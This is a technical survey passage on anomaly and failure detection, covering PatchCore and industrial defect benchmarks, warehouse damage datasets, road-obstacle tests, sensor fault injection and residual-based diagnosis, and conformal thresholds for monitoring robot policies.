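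The network divides each image into 784 overlapping patches and turns each patch into a list of features. PatchCore takes these features from the network's middle layers, because the last layers have lost much of the detail about location and are specialised for ImageNet's categories. It averages each list with those of the neighbouring patches and stores the results from all the normal images in a *memory bank*. For a product with 200 to 300 normal images, the bank holds about 200,000 lists, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026).

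To score a new image x, PatchCore finds the distance from each of its patches to the nearest stored patch, and takes the largest of these distances:

s(x) = max over p in P(x) of ( min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ ),

where P(x) is the set of patches in the image and M is the memory bank. A final adjustment gives more weight to a patch whose nearest stored neighbour is itself unusual. One strange patch is enough to raise an alarm, and the distances also show where the strange patch is.

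Suppose each patch has only two features, and the bank holds three patches from normal bottles: clear glass at (1, 1), shaded glass at (2, 1) and part of the label at (6, 5). A new photograph shows glass, part of the label and a scratch.

| New patch | Distance to clear glass | Distance to shaded glass | Distance to label | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass (1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 5.83 | 1.00 |
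| Label (6, 4) | 5.83 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scratch (5, 1) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 3.00 |

Without the final adjustment, the image scores 3. If the threshold is 2, PatchCore raises an alarm and locates the problem at the scratch.

Searching a full bank is slow, so PatchCore keeps only a sample, chosen so that every discarded patch lies close to one that remains. If the bank in the example could hold only two patches, PatchCore would discard one of the two glass patches, which are 1 apart, and keep the label, which is more than 5 from both. Random sampling would often discard rare but normal patterns like the label, and the detector would then raise false alarms on them. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, keeping 1% of the patches reduced the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered the AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0%.

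### A benchmark near its ceiling

These scores come from MVTec AD, an image dataset that the German machine-vision software company MVTec released in 2019. It covers ten kinds of object, including bottles, cables and screws, and five textures, such as carpet and wood. *MIAD* (2022) reports 3,629 normal training images and 1,725 test images, of which 1,258 show defects. There are 73 types of defect, including dents, scratches and contamination.

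Each product is a separate test with its own normal images, and *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists from 60 images for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts. A hazelnut detector is therefore never tested on screws, and each product lies in much the same position every time.

Scores rose quickly. Across the ten objects, *Noise & pattern* (2025) gives average AUROCs of 56.0% for AnoGAN, an early generative method, 99.2% for PatchCore, and 99.9% for GLASS, a later method. PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, but this count uses the threshold that worked best on those same images, a threshold that an engineer with only normal images could not have chosen.

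By 2025, leading methods' scores for locating defects often differed by less than one percentage point. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues considered this difference too small for a meaningful comparison in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), because training the same method twice can also give different results.

PatchCore's success is some evidence against the worry that a classifier's features omit what an anomaly detector needs. Its network was trained on photographs of dogs and trucks, yet the features in its middle layers also distinguish a cracked hazelnut from an undamaged one. Roth and colleagues still say that the method is limited mainly by how well these features transfer.

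### Changed lighting and transparent parts

Heckler-Kram and colleagues built MVTec AD 2 to be harder, with more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios. Some of the products are transparent or overlap, some vary widely even when normal, and some defects are extremely small. The test images include lighting that may be absent from the training images. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it difficult to fit a method to the answers.

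The main measure in the paper, AU-PRO, measures how well a detector locates defects. It averages the share of each connected defect's pixels that the detector marks, so a short scratch counts as much as a large stain. Lowering the detector's threshold raises this average but also marks more normal pixels by mistake. The strict version used here averages the result over all thresholds at which the detector wrongly marks at most 5% of normal pixels.

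None of the methods that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested reached an average of 60%. *SuperAD* (2025) gives averages of 53.8% for PatchCore and 58.7% for EfficientAD, and both scored below 30% on the hardest products, such as cans and grains of rice. PatchCore scored 93.4% on the original MVTec AD, though on a version of the measure that tolerates more false alarms.

Changed lighting hurts some methods much more than others. *SuperAD* reports that the score of one method, MSFlow, fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a different detector on the public part of the test and found smaller losses. Underexposure lowered their AUROC for whole images by 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points, while overexposure slightly raised it. Defect localization worsened more, with AU-PRO falling by up to 9.3 points under another lighting change. These figures come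 from a single training run of each version.

Researchers usually change the lighting on both normal and defective products. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) describes a more direct test of false alarms, in which only the normal test images change. If a detector mistakes changed conditions for damage, the normal images get higher anomaly scores while the scores for defective images do not rise. The paper also reports tests of detectors on aero-engine blades photographed under real changes in conditions. One variant of its method, designed to separate such changes from defects, reached an AUROC of only 0.73.

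MVTec AD 2 was also the basis of a public competition in 2025. One entry, *RoBiS* (2025), reports a pixel F1 score of 51.0% in the ordinary test and 46.5% under mixed lighting. If TP is the number of defective pixels a detector marks, FP the number of normal pixels it marks and FN the number of defective pixels it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The entry's scores varied widely around this average, from 87.5% on fabric to 1.9% on cans, where it located almost nothing correctly. It was better at identifying which images of cans contained a defect, with an F1 of 60.9%, but a detector that flagged every image would score 67% if half the images contained a defect.

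Many successful entries in 2025 used a separate design or separate settings for each product, according to *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in the following year's competition. The 2026 organisers therefore asked for one method that works for all eight scenarios. Tuning for each product is reasonable in a factory that will make the same can for years, but it doesn't help a picking arm handle a product the warehouse has never stocked before.

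### Damaged products in a warehouse

*Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) presents 238,421 images of 48,376 different items from Amazon's logistics centres. People labelled 100,267 of these images, and 29,316 of those show damage such as dents, tears, spills, opened boxes or missing units. Each image shows one item in a tray from above, under constant light, so lighting is not the difficulty. But the items lie however they land, and their packaging can change.

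A detector gets at most three reference images for each item. These may show the back of a box when the test image shows the front, or they may show an older packaging design. A few show damaged items. No item is used for both training and testing.

| Method | Examples it could use | AUROC | Defects caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| PatchCore | reference images of the item | 54.7% | 2.2% |
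| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model | five examples of defects | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| PatchCore with a network retrained on defects | reference images and labelled training images | 60.1% | 2.4% |
| Vision transformer trained to classify defects | labelled training images | 94.3% | 59.4% |

The vision-language model dates from 2024 and received images reduced to 512 by 512 pixels, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do. PatchCore's score fell from about 99% on MVTec AD to 55%, partly because of false alarms, which Höfer and colleagues traced mostly to differences in pose and appearance between the test image and the references.

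Suppose the bottle has turned, and part of its label now gives the features (3, 4). The nearest of the three stored patches is 3.16 away, farther than the scratch was. A threshold low enough to catch the scratch would therefore also stop the arm for a turned label. Storing labels from every angle would remove this false alarm, but as the bank fills with normal variation, some defects will end up close to a stored patch. For example, a crease that is a defect on a book cover could resemble one stored from a loose plastic bag, where creases are normal.

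Having only three reference images, where MVTec AD offers hundreds, probably doesn't by itself explain PatchCore's poor score of 55%. Roth and colleagues found that on MVTec AD, PatchCore with a single normal image per product roughly matched an older method that had reached 85.5% with all the normal images. Performance depends on how much of the normal variation the images cover, and three images cover little of it when an item can land on any side.

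Variation is less of a problem when there are enough examples of it. Roth and colleagues also tested PatchCore on magnetic tiles whose normal examples vary widely in lighting and size. With about 740 normal images of this one product, the method reached an AUROC of 97.9%. Detecting anomalies by their distance from normal examples thus seems hard only when harmless differences are both large and mostly absent from the stored examples, as with thousands of products that each sell a few times a year.

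The same variation is easier for a picking policy to handle because it can often ignore which side of a box is printed, as long as it finds a surface to grip. A detector has to determine which differences matter, but its references don't contain that information.

The trained vision transformer avoided this problem by learning what damage looks like instead of what each item looks like. Since its training data included none of the test items, what it learned about holes and dents must have carried over from other products. Its false alarms came mainly from oddly shaped items and packaging with designs that look like damage, such as a printed hole. It did worst on rare kinds of damage, such as spills, and on missing units, which are hard to detect without knowing how many there should be.

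It also needed many examples of damage. When only 1% of the training images showed a defect, its AUROC fell to 74.4%. Trained networks did worse when they were also given the reference images, which Höfer and colleagues attribute to their simple method of combining the images by averaging their features. Better ways to use references may exist. The organisers of VAND 4.0, the 2026 edition of the competition, set a task on a successor to this collection.

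Even the best result in the table would mean mostly false alarms in an ordinary warehouse. If 1 in 1,000 items were damaged and the false alarm rate were 1%, only about 1 in 18 of the transformer's alarms would be real.

### When only the arrangement is wrong

Some products are defective even though every part looks normal. A bottle might have two labels, or a box might lack one of its screws. Researchers call these defects *logical anomalies* because they violate a rule about what should be present and where. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) contrasts them with structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents.

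PatchCore as described above can miss logical anomalies completely, because it compares each patch with the whole memory bank, regardless of where in the image the stored patches came from. A photograph with patches (1, 1), (6, 5) and (6, 5) shows glass and two pieces of label, yet it gets the lowest possible score, 0. In practice, the features of each patch also reflect its surroundings, so an unusual boundary between two parts may raise the score a little, but a second label some distance from the first would barely change the score.

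MVTec LOCO, released in 2022, tests for both kinds of anomaly. It has 3,644 images of five kinds of product, including 1,772 normal images for training and 575 normal and 993 anomalous images for testing. Comparing each patch only with stored patches from the same position, as the earlier method PaDiM does, could improve results on such a test, because a label in the wrong place would then look unfamiliar. But this requires every product to lie in the same position in every photograph, and Roth and colleagues shared the bank across positions partly to avoid that requirement.

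Whether an arrangement counts as wrong depends on the product's purpose. Höfer and colleagues give the example of a multi-pack whose units have moved out of order. It looks different from its reference image, but nothing is missing and it can still go to the customer. A detector that flagged every unusual arrangement would reject it. For the warehouse arm, a rule such as "one item per pick" is easy to write and to check with a scale, but compiling a complete list of such rules for millions of products would be much harder.

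### Unknown objects on the road

A self-driving car also has to find anomalies within an image. Its camera network typically assigns each pixel to a known class, such as road, car or pedestrian, and a detector marks the pixels that belong to none of them. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) tests such detectors on ordinary street photographs with objects pasted in, and on photographs of real objects that people placed on roads. Pasting provides exact labels with very little work, but a detector may react to a mismatched edge or shadow that a real object would not have.

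*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses real, hand-labelled photographs and sets two tasks. In the first, an anomaly is any object of a kind absent from training, wherever it appears. In the second, the detector must find every object on the road ahead, whether or not its kind is known, and nothing outside the drivable area counts.

The obstacle task is closer to what a driver needs, and it defines normal much more narrowly, as an empty road surface. An unusual statue beside the road cannot cause a false alarm because it is outside the tested area, and a fallen bicycle on the road counts as an obstacle even though bicycles are familiar. Road surfaces vary, with wet patches, shadows and repairs, but far less than whole streets do. Even so, the methods that *SegmentMeIfYouCan* compared in 2021 had difficulty with both tasks. These methods predate the large pretrained networks that did best at detecting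 unfamiliar objects in the tests on image classifiers.

Obstacles usually cover very few pixels, so road benchmarks use a measure that depends on how rare the obstacle pixels are. Suppose an image has 2 million pixels and a piece of debris covers 2,000 of them. A detector that marks 95% of the debris and 1% of everything else correctly marks 1,900 pixels and wrongly marks about 20,000, so its precision is about 9%. *Average precision* averages this figure as the detector lowers its threshold to find more of the debris. Detectors based on a network's confidence tend to raise many false alarms along the edges between road, kerb and cars, where the network is least confident about which class a pixel belongs to.

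However, counting pixels gives more weight to closer objects. An object at twice the distance covers about a quarter as many pixels, so a detector can miss distant debris with little effect on its score. At motorway speed, detecting distant debris matters most, because it may be too late to brake for anything nearer.

### Training on artificial defects

When real defects are scarce, researchers can create artificial ones. CutPaste cuts a piece out of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in it and trains a network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. DRAEM blends foreign textures into normal images, and GLASS also creates artificial anomalies by disturbing a network's features. All three methods learn a boundary around normal images without real defects.

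On MVTec AD, that boundary works well for real defects. *Noise & pattern* lists average AUROCs for the ten objects of 94.4% for CutPaste, 97.4% for DRAEM and 99.9% for GLASS, compared with 99.2% for PatchCore, which uses no artificial defects. But most of the defects in MVTec AD are small local changes, much like a pasted patch, and their photographs have been public since 2019, so anyone inventing an artificial defect could see what the real ones looked like.

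Evidence from a working factory suggests that artificial defects are a good starting point for training detectors but don't fully replace real ones. *ISP-AD* (2026) tested detectors on 559,049 samples of screen-printed surfaces, with both artificial defects and real ones from the factory floor. Training on artificial defects produced a usable first detector. Adding a small number of real defects then improved detection of kinds of defect that had not appeared in training.

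The same approach helped with mobile robots. In *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, Mantegazza (2024) studied how to detect hazards such as dense fog or piercing debris. His first detector, trained only on normal images, found every anomaly in demonstrations with a wheeled robot in a laboratory and a drone in a factory. These trials were small and had no measured false alarm rate. In a later experiment, adding a few known anomalies to the normal images used to train another detector raised its AUC by 9.6% across all anomalies.

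Image generators now make it easy to produce a wide variety of defects. *AnomalyVFM* (2026) describes a generated training set with 204 types of anomaly, almost three times as many as MVTec AD. The defects are also smaller, covering 2.5% of the image on average, compared with 4.4% in MVTec AD. Such a set should make a detector less dependent on any one kind of pasted patch. But like the traffic simulator without mattresses, it mostly contains what its designers thought of, and training on surface defects does little to prepare a detector for a missing screw.

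### What a collection of anomalies leaves out

A benchmark can only contain anomalies that somebody noticed. Höfer and colleagues trained a classifier on images of items that warehouse workers had flagged as damaged, then used it to find more candidates. This is a sensible way to find nearly 30,000 rare events, but the collection is unlikely to include damage that the workers overlooked and that doesn't resemble what they found. The 94.3% therefore measures how well a network finds the kinds of damage that people and an earlier network could find.

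Some damage doesn't show in a photograph, and in one of the Amazon images, a thin stripe on a CD case could be either a crack or a reflection. *ARMBench* (2023), a collection of mistakes by a warehouse robot, covers damaged packages and picks in which the arm lifted more than one item. Its videos leave out the multiple picks because they aren't visible from some camera viewpoints. Excluding them makes the test fairer to the detector, but the robot will still make this mistake.

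The share of anomalies in these collections also does not indicate how often they occur in practice. About 32% of the test images in the Amazon collection and 73% of those in MVTec AD show damage, because researchers need enough defects to measure how well systems detect them. The collections do not show how serious each mistake would be, although Höfer and colleagues separate minor damage from major damage.

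Researchers could make better use of the anomalies they have by leaving one kind at a time out of training. For example, they could train a network on six of the seven types of damage in the Amazon collection and test it on the seventh, spills. That would show how well the training carries over to a new type of damage under the same lamp and with a clean, working camera.

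## Experiments with faulty sensors

A working robot's camera soon produces flawed images. Grease smears the lens, low sun causes glare, a loose cable drops frames, or a knock turns the camera by a degree. The data reaching the robot's networks are then abnormal even when the scene is normal.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or several of these. It counts fog and glare as faults even though the sensor still works as designed in these conditions.

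### Why a fault can look like part of the scene

A reading depends on both the scene and the sensor. In the simplest case, a distance reading is

y = d + b + e,

where d is the true distance, b is the error due to a fault, and e is ordinary noise. Ignoring noise, a reading of 42 m fits a healthy sensor and a car 42 m away. It fits equally well a car 30 m away and a fault that adds 12 m. A network trained only on data from healthy sensors has in effect learned that b is zero, so it attributes the whole reading to the scene.

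Other faults create the same ambiguity. A lidar channel detects no reflections when it points at open air or when it has failed. A dark image can mean night or a covered lens. A frozen camera may keep sending a sharp picture of an empty road after a pedestrian has stepped into the road. A detector that checks each frame separately for unfamiliar images can't flag the frozen picture, because nothing in it is unfamiliar.

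The network's confidence is no safeguard against faulty sensors because, like its predictions, it depends only on the data received. A network can be confidently wrong about damaged data, just as it can about unfamiliar objects. Rahman and colleagues describe work in which different measures of uncertainty responded to different kinds of sensor damage, so a monitor that relies on one measure may miss some faults.

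### What injected faults do to driving perception

In *fault injection*, researchers take recordings from working sensors and damage the data in a known way. The positions of cars and pedestrians in the recordings are already labelled, so they can easily measure how much accuracy a system loses.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 30 camera-only systems and three that combine cameras with lidar. They applied eight kinds of damage, each at three severities, to street recordings from the public data set nuScenes. To simulate a camera crash, for example, they removed the images from two, four or five of the car's six cameras. The nuScenes detection score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well a system finds objects with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed.

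The table shows the percentage of its ordinary score that each of three camera-only detectors kept, averaged over the severities.

| Damage | DETR3D (ordinary score 0.422) | Sparse4D (0.544) | BEVerse, tiny version (0.467) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Fog | 93% | 71% | 60% |
| Fewer colours | 75% | 61% | 56% |
| Cameras removed | 68% | 53% | 68% |
| Darkness | 66% | 46% | 13% |
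| Motion blur | 63% | 46% | 57% |
| Lost frames | 62% | 48% | 65% |
| Snow | 45% | 42% | 14% |

Systems that scored higher on clean data generally scored higher on damaged data too. Sparse4D was an exception. It scored much higher than DETR3D on clean data, but both scored about 0.30 when averaged over all eight kinds of damage. The amount of visible change is a poor predictor of how much a score falls. Motion blur hardly alters the overall distribution of pixel values, yet it lowered DETR3D's score by 37%, while overexposure lowered it by 5%.

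Combining sensors helps, but a network can come to depend on one much more than another. BEVFusion, which detects objects using cameras and lidar, scored 0.714 with both working and 0.680 with every camera image black. When the lidar kept only the points in a 90-degree sector ahead, the score fell to 0.334, and with no lidar points it fell to zero. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 0.412. The camera images therefore contained enough information to find many objects, but the network trained on both sensors had not learned to detect them without lidar.

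In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) damaged lidar data as well as images and tested five detectors that combine the two. The last column below gives the range across these detectors, again averaged over severities.

| Fault | Mild, medium and severe versions | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missing camera frames | 20%, 40%, 60% dropped | 84–99% |
| Missing lidar points, at random | 70%, 80%, 90% removed | 85–93% |
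| Missing lidar beams | 16, 8, 4 of 32 left | 63–79% |
| Camera and lidar misaligned | 1°, 2°, 3°, in 20%, 40%, 60% of the data | 69–81% |
| Fog, in both sensors | visibility of 300, 150, 50 m | 58–81% |
| Snow, in both sensors | 5, 35, 70 mm an hour | 75–83% |

Removing an average of 80% of the points at random did less harm than removing about 71% of the beams. This is presumably because lost beams leave whole strips of the scene empty, whereas random losses leave a few points on most objects.

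CMT, the most robust detector overall, was trained with one sensor missing at random. DeepInteraction, which mixes camera and lidar data at an early stage, did worst in fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues think both design choices matter, though they want training with missing sensors tested on more kinds of network. Newer designs, such as the one in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), target damage to cameras, lidar or both.

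These tests measure how well a system copes with damage, not whether it detects the damage, and coping well can make detection harder. Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors masks a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. BEVFusion kept 95% of its score when all its camera images were black, so its output would give little sign that the cameras had failed. The car would then be driving without a backup for its lidar. A check for black images is easy to write, but a slightly blurred image or rotated camera is harder to detect.

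### Detecting a fault by disagreement

Engineers can separate a fault from the scene if they have a second estimate of the same quantity. The difference between the two estimates is called a *residual*. For two sensors that measure the same distance,

r = y₁ − y₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The true distance d cancels out, leaving only faults and noise, so this test needs no model of what normal scenes look like. A mattress on the road is as far from the lidar as from the radar, so the test still works provided that both detect it.

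Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar measure the distance to the car ahead as 42.0, 30.0 and 30.6 m. Their ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.5 m. The residual, which is the difference between two sensors' readings, has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of the squares of those two sensors' standard deviations. If a comparison fails when the residual is more than three of its standard deviations from zero in either direction, healthy sensors fail about 0.3% of the time.

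| Comparison | Residual | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 12.0 m | 6.0 m | fail |
| Camera and radar | 11.4 m | 6.2 m | fail |
| Lidar and radar | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | pass |

With only the camera and the lidar, the car could detect a fault but not identify the faulty sensor. Adding the radar makes it possible to identify a single faulty sensor. If only the lidar were faulty, it would disagree with both other sensors, and the camera would agree with the radar. Here the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other, so a faulty camera is the only single fault that fits. But the results would be the same if the lidar and the radar both read 12 m short.

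Small faults are harder to detect. With a camera error of 3 m, the difference between the camera and lidar readings would exceed the 6 m threshold in only about 7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 successive residuals cuts the noise to a quarter, if successive errors are independent. The threshold can then drop to 1.5 m, and the test detects a 3 m error almost every time. Collecting 16 readings at ten a second takes 1.6 seconds, during which a car on a motorway travels nearly 50 m.

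The second estimate can also come from a physical model. If a parked car is 50 m ahead and the robot drives towards it at 10 m a second, the distance should be 40 m one second later. A frozen camera would still give 50 m. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) suggests similar checks, such as rejecting a satellite-based position that the map shows to be in water, or accelerations that the car's brakes couldn't produce.

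### How many faults the tests can locate

Their main contribution is to adapt a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. A healthy unit's tests of other units are always right, while a faulty unit's tests can give any result. A system is *t-diagnosable* if the results always identify every faulty unit, as long as there are no more than t of them. This requires

n ≥ 2t + 1

units, which means three to locate one fault and five to locate two. With four units, two faulty ones could agree with each other and disagree with the two healthy ones, and nothing would show which pair was right. The tests also have to connect the units well enough. Five units in a ring, each testing only the next, can locate one fault but not always two.

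Antonante and colleagues applied the theory to a system of 11 modules that works out a car's position. The tests at a single instant are always enough to locate one faulty module. For three modules that update 100 times a second, tests across three successive readings raise the number of locatable faults from one to three. However, the theory counts a faulty module again at each instant, so a single module that stays faulty throughout accounts for all three faults.

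In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested the approach in a simulator on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles found by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the module that combines their outputs, and checked for any that were missing, misclassified or more than 2.5 m out of place. The scenarios, some of them set in rain, in fog or at night, included an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road.

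The number of failures the system was guaranteed to locate depended on the tests. It was guaranteed to locate five if a test always failed when anything it compared was wrong, but only three if a test might pass when everything it compared was wrong, as when two sensors miss the same obstacle. It was not guaranteed to locate any if a test might pass whenever anything was wrong, which is the easiest kind of test to build.

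The best method learned from examples how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm, then computed the most probable set of failures. It correctly judged 93.3% of the possible failures to be present or absent, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that blamed whichever module the designers trusted less. The 93.3% overstates how well the method detected failures, because it found only about 67% of those present. Raising an alarm at every failed test was a better way to decide whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

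These figures come from 165 test samples. The failures arose from difficult scenes, not damaged hardware, so the figures are better evidence about missed obstacles than about dirty lenses. A lost calibration might also go undetected. A camera turned by 3° misplaces an object 50 m away by 2.6 m, just over the 2.5 m tolerance, but it misplaces an object 20 m away by only 1 m.

### When several sensors fail together

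In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. For a few metres, neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs in varying light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

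Engineers call a fault *common-cause* when one event disables several sensors at once. Suppose each of three sensors is useless at one moment in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together at one moment in a billion. If dense fog blinds all three at one moment in 100,000, joint failures are about 10,000 times as common, and adding a fourth sensor that fog also blinds doesn't help.

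This is a reason to combine sensors that work on different physical principles. Radar works well in bad weather, though reflections can make it detect objects that aren't there. A system that relies on cameras alone lacks this protection, and US regulators have investigated how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility. A map is another useful reference, because fog doesn't change it. If the map shows a building 80 m ahead and neither the camera nor the lidar detects it, something is probably limiting both.

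Different sensors can still share a power supply, a clock or a gap in their training data. In an example from Antonante and colleagues, two classifiers trained on similar data assign the same wrong label to an object, so comparing their outputs can't reveal the error.

### Are sensor faults better specified than unknown objects?

Engineers can list many of the ways a camera breaks, but not every object that might appear on a road. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 programs that damage recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each program has four severity levels and labels every frame it damages. An engineer can therefore measure how often a monitor detects each listed fault, on as many frames as necessary, but cannot do this for unknown objects in general.

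Training on simulated faults may also have little effect on performance with ordinary data. When Xie and colleagues added damaged images to DETR3D's training, its score on ordinary data barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.424. By contrast, outlier exposure, the comparable method for unknown objects, lowered accuracy on ordinary data in tests by Li and colleagues.

However, the experiments so far only partly support the idea that faults are easier to detect. The injection tests measured lost accuracy rather than alarms, and the Apollo experiment, which did count alarms, injected no hardware faults. It is also uncertain how closely simulated damage resembles real damage. Public recordings of bad conditions mostly show bad weather, so there are few real hardware, calibration or software faults to compare with.

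The list of faults is also never complete, because faults can combine. The 94 programs alone form 4,371 pairs, or about 70,000 if each fault can have any of four severities. Many of these pairs will never matter, but some can defeat a check that works for each fault separately. For example, if dirt blurs the camera while a knock turns the lidar, the radar's readings will match neither sensor's, and a monitor designed for single faults may flag the radar as faulty.

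## Experiments on robots that monitor their own learned tasks

Experiments on working robots come closest to a direct comparison between carrying out a routine and noticing that it has gone wrong. Researchers can use the same rollouts to count how often a policy succeeds and how often a monitor detects that it is failing. Tests that use photographs or damaged recordings measure detection apart from any task.

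### How reliably policies perform their tasks

The arm that Kim and colleagues tested in a factory completed 322 of 324 operations, but it did only one job in one place. Most experiments on monitoring use less reliable policies and much shorter runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to fold a towel twice and push it to the corner of a table. It succeeded in 48 of 50 rollouts (96%), so its true success rate is probably between 86% and just over 99%.

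They also tested their policies under small changes that the training data rarely or never contained.

| Task | Usual conditions | Changed conditions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (robot) | 96% | 58% | towel crumpled, spatula beside it |
| Wiping up a spill (robot) | 82% | 52% | green towel instead of white or grey |
| Moving a can (simulator) | 98% | 84% | camera raised by 10 cm during the task |
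| Handing over a hammer (simulator) | 85% | 63% | the same |
| Assembling a tool frame (simulator) | 77% | 53% | the same |

According to *SAFE* (2025), evaluations of vision-language-action models from 2023 and 2024 found success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks from their training, but only 30–60% on new ones. Newer models may do better, but they still fail often. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, π0.5, on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 61% of rollouts on a set of tasks with cubes and 64% on a set of kitchen tasks. A learned routine can thus be very reliable, but usually only in conditions close to those in which people demonstrated it.

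### Scoring how unfamiliar a moment is

Xu and colleagues trained their monitor, FAIL-Detect, only on successful demonstrations, because even a simple task can fail in many ways. When one of their policies had to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes never picked up the nut, sometimes dropped it early or late, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. At each check, FAIL-Detect computes a score from the latest camera features and the robot's state, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

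The experiments compared several scores for how unfamiliar an observation is. The most consistent one uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary random noise. The network tends to turn unfamiliar observations into unusually large numbers, so the sum of their squares serves as the score. Another score uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to imitate it on the successful demonstrations. The score is the size of the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations.

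### One threshold for a whole rollout

A monitor checks the robot many times during a rollout, which makes it difficult to choose a threshold. Suppose it makes 200 checks, and a normal check exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. If the checks are independent, a successful rollout passes all of them with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The monitor would therefore interrupt 87% of successful rollouts. Successive checks usually resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, but an engineer can't calculate how much lower from the 1% rate alone.

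Conformal prediction avoids this problem if the engineer treats each rollout as a single case. The engineer takes the highest score from each of 19 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the largest of these. A new successful rollout from the same source then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, no matter how many checks it contains or how closely they depend on one another.

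The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the engineer might have recorded. The chance that all 19 fall in the lowest-scoring 90% of successful rollouts is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, and the monitor then interrupts more than 10% of successful rollouts. Recording more rollouts reduces this risk.

A constant threshold also ignores the fact that some stages of a task normally score higher than others. FAIL-Detect therefore lets the threshold vary over time. It uses some of the recorded successes to compute the average score μ_t at each moment t and a normal spread s_t around it. In each of the remaining successes, it finds the largest value of

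(score − μ_t) / s_t,

and it chooses a number h that about 95% of these values don't exceed. The threshold at moment t is then μ_t + h·s_t. The table shows how this might work, with h = 2, when the picking arm drops a bottle just before placing it.

| Stage | Average score | Normal spread | Threshold | Score in the failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Gripping | 6 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
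| Placing | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

A constant threshold would have to be about 12 to allow for normal gripping, so it would miss the drop. The varying threshold detects the drop, but it works only if rollouts proceed at a similar pace. If the arm sometimes needs three attempts to grip a bottle, the monitor may compare its scores for gripping with the normal scores for placing.

Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a monitor detects and the share of successes it doesn't flag. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in the simulator and 74% on the robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures average the best score in each setting, so an engineer who chose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

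### What the guarantee leaves out

Because conformal prediction limits only false alarms, even a useless monitor can satisfy the guarantee. Suppose a monitor ignores the robot and gives each rollout a random score. A threshold set from 19 successful rollouts still keeps its false alarm rate at 5%, but the monitor flags only 5% of failures. Only tests on real failures can show whether a monitor detects them better than chance.

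The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the highest score in each of the 19 recorded rollouts is 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 31, so the threshold is 31. If new lamps add 10 to every score, 10 of those 19 rollouts would raise an alarm, although the arm performs exactly as before.

Xu and colleagues got similar results. In the simulator, thresholds set from ordinary rollouts still worked after the camera moved. But when the robot faced a crumpled towel or a green one, most of the monitors flagged most rollouts, and some flagged nearly all the successful ones. New thresholds based on successful rollouts in the changed conditions generally worked better, but an engineer can set these only for changes that have already happened or that someone foresaw.

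Xu and colleagues point out that many successes in the changed conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable if a clumsy movement could hurt somebody. If the only goal is a folded towel, warnings about these successes are false alarms, and too many of them would make the robot useless in the changed conditions, where it needs a monitor.

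### Checking whether successive plans agree

A monitor can also check the policy's planned movements for signs of trouble. A policy usually plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan has the robot reach for the left side of a bottle in those moments and the new one has it reach for the right, the policy may be in trouble.

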